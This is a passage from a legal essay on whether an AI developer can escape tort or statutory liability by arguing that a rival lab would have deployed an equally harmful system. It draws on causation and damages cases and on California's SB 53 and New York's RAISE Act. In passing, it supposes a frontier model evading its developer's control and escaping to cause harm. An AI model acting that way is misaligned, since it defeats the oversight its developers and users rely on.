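Section 27 covers acts that "occur", and in the standby case Lab B never deploys, so only Section 26 is left. If Lab A had held back, the catastrophe would have happened anyway. A literal reader of the two sections would therefore conclude that nobody caused it, even though Lab A's system did all the damage. Yet if Lab B had deployed too, both labs would be causes.

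A court could avoid that conclusion by asking about the deaths that happened on 3 March rather than about catastrophe in general. In law, someone who shortens a life has caused a death, so if Lab B would have deployed two days later, that delay would be enough to make Lab A a but-for cause. If there were no delay, the court would have to avoid it another way, either by extending Section 27 to rivals who were only ready to act or by holding that an act that never happened can't displace one that did.

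The burden of proof also limits the defence. As Robertson explains, a claimant in an American civil case normally has to persuade the court that causation is more likely than not. In the earlier example of two systems with unrelated flaws, it was 91% likely that no catastrophe would have happened without Lab A, so the victims would win on the but-for test even though Lab B was determined to deploy. If the two systems shared a flaw, that likelihood would be only 10%, and the victims would need the exception. Lab A therefore has to persuade the court that Lab B's system would probably have done the same damage, not just that Lab B was about to deploy it.

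Courts reviewing coal mines have dealt with the closest civil counterpart to a standby rival. Gloucester Resources wanted to dig an open-cut mine near the town of Gloucester in New South Wales. When opponents objected to the greenhouse gases from burning its coal, the company replied that steelmakers would otherwise buy the same amount from mines elsewhere, which lawyers call the market substitution argument. In *Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston refused the mine because of both its effect on the climate and its harm to the town and scenery.

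Preston found that the company had not proved that other mines would fill the gap. He also held, as a matter of principle, that an unacceptable environmental impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain alternative might cause the same one. Because he specified "hypothetical and uncertain", a company could still try the argument if it could name its replacement and prove that the replacement was ready. But his reasoning puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to go ahead, and a regulator could put the same burden on an AI lab seeking permission to deploy.

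Later decisions have gone both ways:

- In 2022 the Land Court of Queensland rejected a similar argument from Waratah Coal and recommended that the state refuse its mine.
- In 2023 the Federal Court of Australia upheld decisions in which the environment minister had accepted the argument for two coal mines, and an appeal failed in 2024.
- Also in 2024, the High Court in London cancelled permission for a mine at Whitehaven, finding a legal flaw in the assumption that it would add nothing to global emissions.

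These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Australian federal judges had to decide whether the minister had acted lawfully in accepting the prediction, not whether it was true. None of these courts has held that a company may do something harmful whenever someone else would. In 2017, an American appeals court had already called it irrational to assume that other coal would replace every tonne left in the ground, since extra supply lowers the price and people then burn more. AI may well be similar, since a new system can add to total use instead of displacing a rival's. Lab A's deployment adds most to the risk when that happens.

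The same argument came up in the war crimes case of Dražen Erdemović, a Bosnian Serb soldier whose unit shot about 1,200 Muslim men and boys on a farm in July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica. He estimated that he had killed about seventy of them. He said he refused at first and was then told to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. In October 1997 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal in The Hague ruled three to two that duress cannot be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce the sentence. The tribunal later sentenced him to five years.

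Judge Antonio Cassese dissented. He thought that duress could excuse even killing if a person met four conditions:

1. The person faced an immediate threat of death or serious injury.
2. There was no adequate way to escape it.
3. The crime was not out of proportion to the threat.
4. The person had not voluntarily got into the situation.

Cassese accepted that a person who kills others to save himself will rarely meet the third condition. But he thought a soldier might meet it if other members of the squad would almost certainly have killed the victims anyway. In that case, a soldier who refuses loses his own life and saves nobody. Judges McDonald and Vohrah, in the majority, preferred an absolute rule to weighing lives in this way.

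Even Cassese would not have let a volunteer in the firing squad plead that his bullet made no difference. The presence of other killers mattered to him only because Erdemović also faced death. Lab A risks losing only customers and investors. If it joined the race knowing that rivals would press it to deploy unsafe systems, it would also have trouble meeting Cassese's fourth condition, that the accused must not have voluntarily brought about the duress. Cassese was the judge most sympathetic to Erdemović, yet his reasoning gives almost no support to a developer who argues that someone else would have deployed the system.

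### Causing a loss without owing all of it

Lab A has a better argument on damages than on causation. Civil damages are meant to put victims where they would have been without the wrong, so a defendant who was a cause of a loss may still owe little if the victim would soon have suffered the same loss in another way.

The classic case is *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932). A fourteen-year-old boy was sitting on the frame of a bridge in New Hampshire when he lost his balance. He grabbed an electric wire to save himself, and the current killed him. The company could be liable for the exposed live wire, but the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a jury had to consider what would have happened if the wire had been dead. If the boy would have fallen to his death, the company owed nothing for the loss of his life, and at most damages for any pain from the shock. If he would have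 survived with serious injuries, it owed the value of a life with those injuries.

Canadian law separates the two questions in much the same way. Alexi's *The rules of damages in Athey v. Leonati* summarises the leading case, under which a defendant whose act was a cause of damage is fully liable for it, even if there were other causes. But the defendant does not have to leave the victim better off than before, or pay for losses the victim would have suffered anyway.

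Applying *Dillon* to the labs could reduce damages almost to nothing. Suppose Lab A's system destroys a hospital's records two days before Lab B's would have. On the strictest comparison, Lab A owes damages only for two days without records. It would likewise owe for only two days of life if its system killed a patient whom Lab B's would have killed two days later.

Unlike the boy's fall, however, Lab B's deployment would have been wrongful. According to *Damages* (Sebok, 2024), the rules in a draft of the Restatement's part on remedies depend on whether the other cause was wrongful and whether it took effect at the same moment or later.

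| Timing | The other cause was also wrongful | The other cause was innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both strike together | Both wrongdoers may have to pay all or part of the damages | The draft takes no position |
| The other cause comes later, before trial | The first wrongdoer keeps paying after the second event | The first wrongdoer pays only up to the innocent event |

Sebok illustrates the second row with a basketball player who earns $1 million a year on a five-year contract. A careless cyclist ends the player's career on the first day. A year later, just before the trial, a doctor's malpractice causes an injury that would have ended the player's career anyway. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million, but would owe $1 million if a natural disease had caused the second injury.

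Under this rule, Lab B's wrong would not reduce the damages Lab A owes. Sebok thinks the rule is inconsistent because it lets a disease, but not a second wrongdoer, relieve the first wrongdoer of liability for later losses. He also objects to the discount for natural events. He imagines a woman who loses the ability to have children through someone's negligence and, a year later, contracts a disease that would have had the same effect. The draft would compensate her for only that year, even though her disappointment would last a lifetime.

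There is a reason to treat a second wrongdoer differently from a disease, although it does not answer all of Sebok's points. If the cyclist could deduct the losses that the doctor would have caused, and the doctor could reply that the player's career was already over, the player would recover only one year's pay from two people who both wronged him. A deduction for disease does not let one wrongdoer avoid liability by pointing to another, because nobody can sue a disease. Owen used much the same reasoning to hold the railway liable for the Wisconsin fire.

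Under the draft, courts also should not reduce the damages for a real loss on account of "hypothetical events that did not occur". In the standby case, Lab B's deployment is such an event. But the boy's fall to the ground in *Dillon* did not occur either, so a court would have to explain why the fall can reduce damages and Lab B's deployment cannot. The best explanation is probably that the boy was already falling and nobody had to decide anything more, while Lab B still had to choose to deploy. If Lab B had already signed the launch order and only Lab A's announcement stopped it, the two cases would be much closer.

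Even a court that did compare Lab A's victims with Lab B's hypothetical ones might still hold Lab A liable. Robertson reports a suggestion by the legal scholar William Prosser about the rental car with no brakes and the driver who never tried them. If the company had supplied working brakes, the victim would have had a good claim against the driver. Prosser suggested that the company should therefore pay for destroying that claim, and the driver for destroying the claim against the company.

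The same reasoning applies to the labs. If Lab A had held back, Lab B would have done the damage, and the victims could have sued Lab B. Suppose the hospital lost $10 million and would have had a 60% chance of recovering it all from Lab B. Lab A took away a claim worth $6 million on average, and it would owe that much even if the records would have been destroyed anyway. Few scholars and even fewer judges have supported Prosser's idea. A real catastrophe might also bankrupt whichever lab caused it, which would make the lost claim worth very little. But the idea shows a gap in the "someone else" argument when Lab A uses it to dispute damages. Lab A compares the victims' injuries with those they would have suffered if it had held back, but leaves out the compensation Lab B would then have owed them.

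### What the AI statutes count as a contribution

After *Burrage*, much depends on the verb in a statute. Scalia noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead of "results from", and that some states had adopted special rules for concurrent causes. The first American laws on advanced AI use looser language, closer to "contributes to".

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, including its deployment, will "materially contribute" to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as a model evading its developer's or user's control.

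Lab A would find it hard to use replaceability against that definition, because a system that does the damage contributes to it whether or not another would have done the same. Each system also contributes in the simultaneous case. The word "materially" might exclude a lab whose agents sent one request in fifteen million, but nobody has said how large a contribution must be to count. In *Burrage*, the government could not say how important a contributing cause had to be when asked, which was one of Scalia's reasons for rejecting its test.

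SB 53 excludes risks from information that a model provides if people can already get that information in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model". The law therefore compares a model with what people could find without AI. A developer can point to a textbook or website that explains how to make a weapon, but not to a rival's chatbot. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose system escapes control and does harm itself, even if every competitor has a system that would do the same.

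The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to harm "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. It had no matching exclusion for information available elsewhere. A developer can enable a harm even if Lab B would have enabled the same one. If another person deliberately used the model to do harm, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it, a phrase the Massachusetts court had abandoned as confusing four years earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, so California's wording is now the more important of the two.

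Neither definition determines who pays after a catastrophe. SB 53 is mainly about transparency, and the state can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Victims have to sue for compensation under ordinary tort law, where the but-for test is still the starting point. A lab could breach its duty to report a risk of "materially contributing" to a disaster and later argue in a different court that it did not cause the disaster.

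### Proving which system did it

All of this assumes that a court knows what each system did, which Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) doubt. In *Catastrophic Liability*, they argue that AI companies disclose so little about their testing and safety measures that it is hard to assign liability when something goes wrong. They propose detailed documentation, borrowing from nuclear power and aviation. The EU considered making claims easier through an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases, but abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

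Records matter even more for the "someone else" argument than for an ordinary claim. Victims need Lab A's logs to show what its system did, and Lab A needs Lab B's internal plans to show what Lab B would have done. Lab B has strong reason to deny that it was about to release a dangerous system. If victims must prove that the harm would not have happened anyway, they may have to investigate two secretive companies. A court could reasonably require Lab A to prove its claim about Lab B, as Owen required the railway to prove where the other fire came from.

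Courts sometimes hold wrongdoers liable even when nobody can find out which of them did the damage. West describes *Fairchild*, a British case about a man who developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed him to asbestos. Scientists could not identify whose asbestos had started the disease, but the House of Lords held the employers liable because each had materially increased the risk. West objects that the judges relaxed the causation requirement simply because they thought the employers ought to pay, and that this makes the law unpredictable.

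New York's highest court went further with DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that injured some of their daughters decades later. Few of the daughters could identify the company that had made their mothers' pills, so the court made manufacturers pay in proportion to their share of the market. Wright and Puppe note that the court would not let a company escape liability even by proving that it had not caused a particular woman's injury. Such exemptions would have made liability disproportionate to market share.

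These rules would suit a case where several labs had deployed near-copies of one flawed system and the logs that could show whose copy caused the harm were gone. They don't extend naturally to the standby case, because Lab B had no share of the market in the dangerous product and exposed nobody to it. And if investigators know that Lab A's system caused the harm, there is no uncertainty about the cause for a special rule to resolve.

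A lab may also defend its carelessness by arguing that all its competitors behave the same way. This argument is about what counts as reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that went to sea without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the tug's owners at fault because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. An industry's habits are evidence of what care requires, but a whole industry can fall short. If every lab skips the same alignment test, that may show both that a rival would have been just as careless and that all the labs were negligent.

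Whatever causal test a court uses, a very large catastrophe might do more damage than any company could pay for, or leave too few people to sue. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of an uninsurable disaster. A lab would then pay for the risk it took while courts could still make it pay. This would also weaken the "someone else" argument in practice, because Lab A would have to show that Lab B's system would have caused the same small accident to the same victims. That is much harder than showing that Lab B's system would also have caused a catastrophe that killed everyone.
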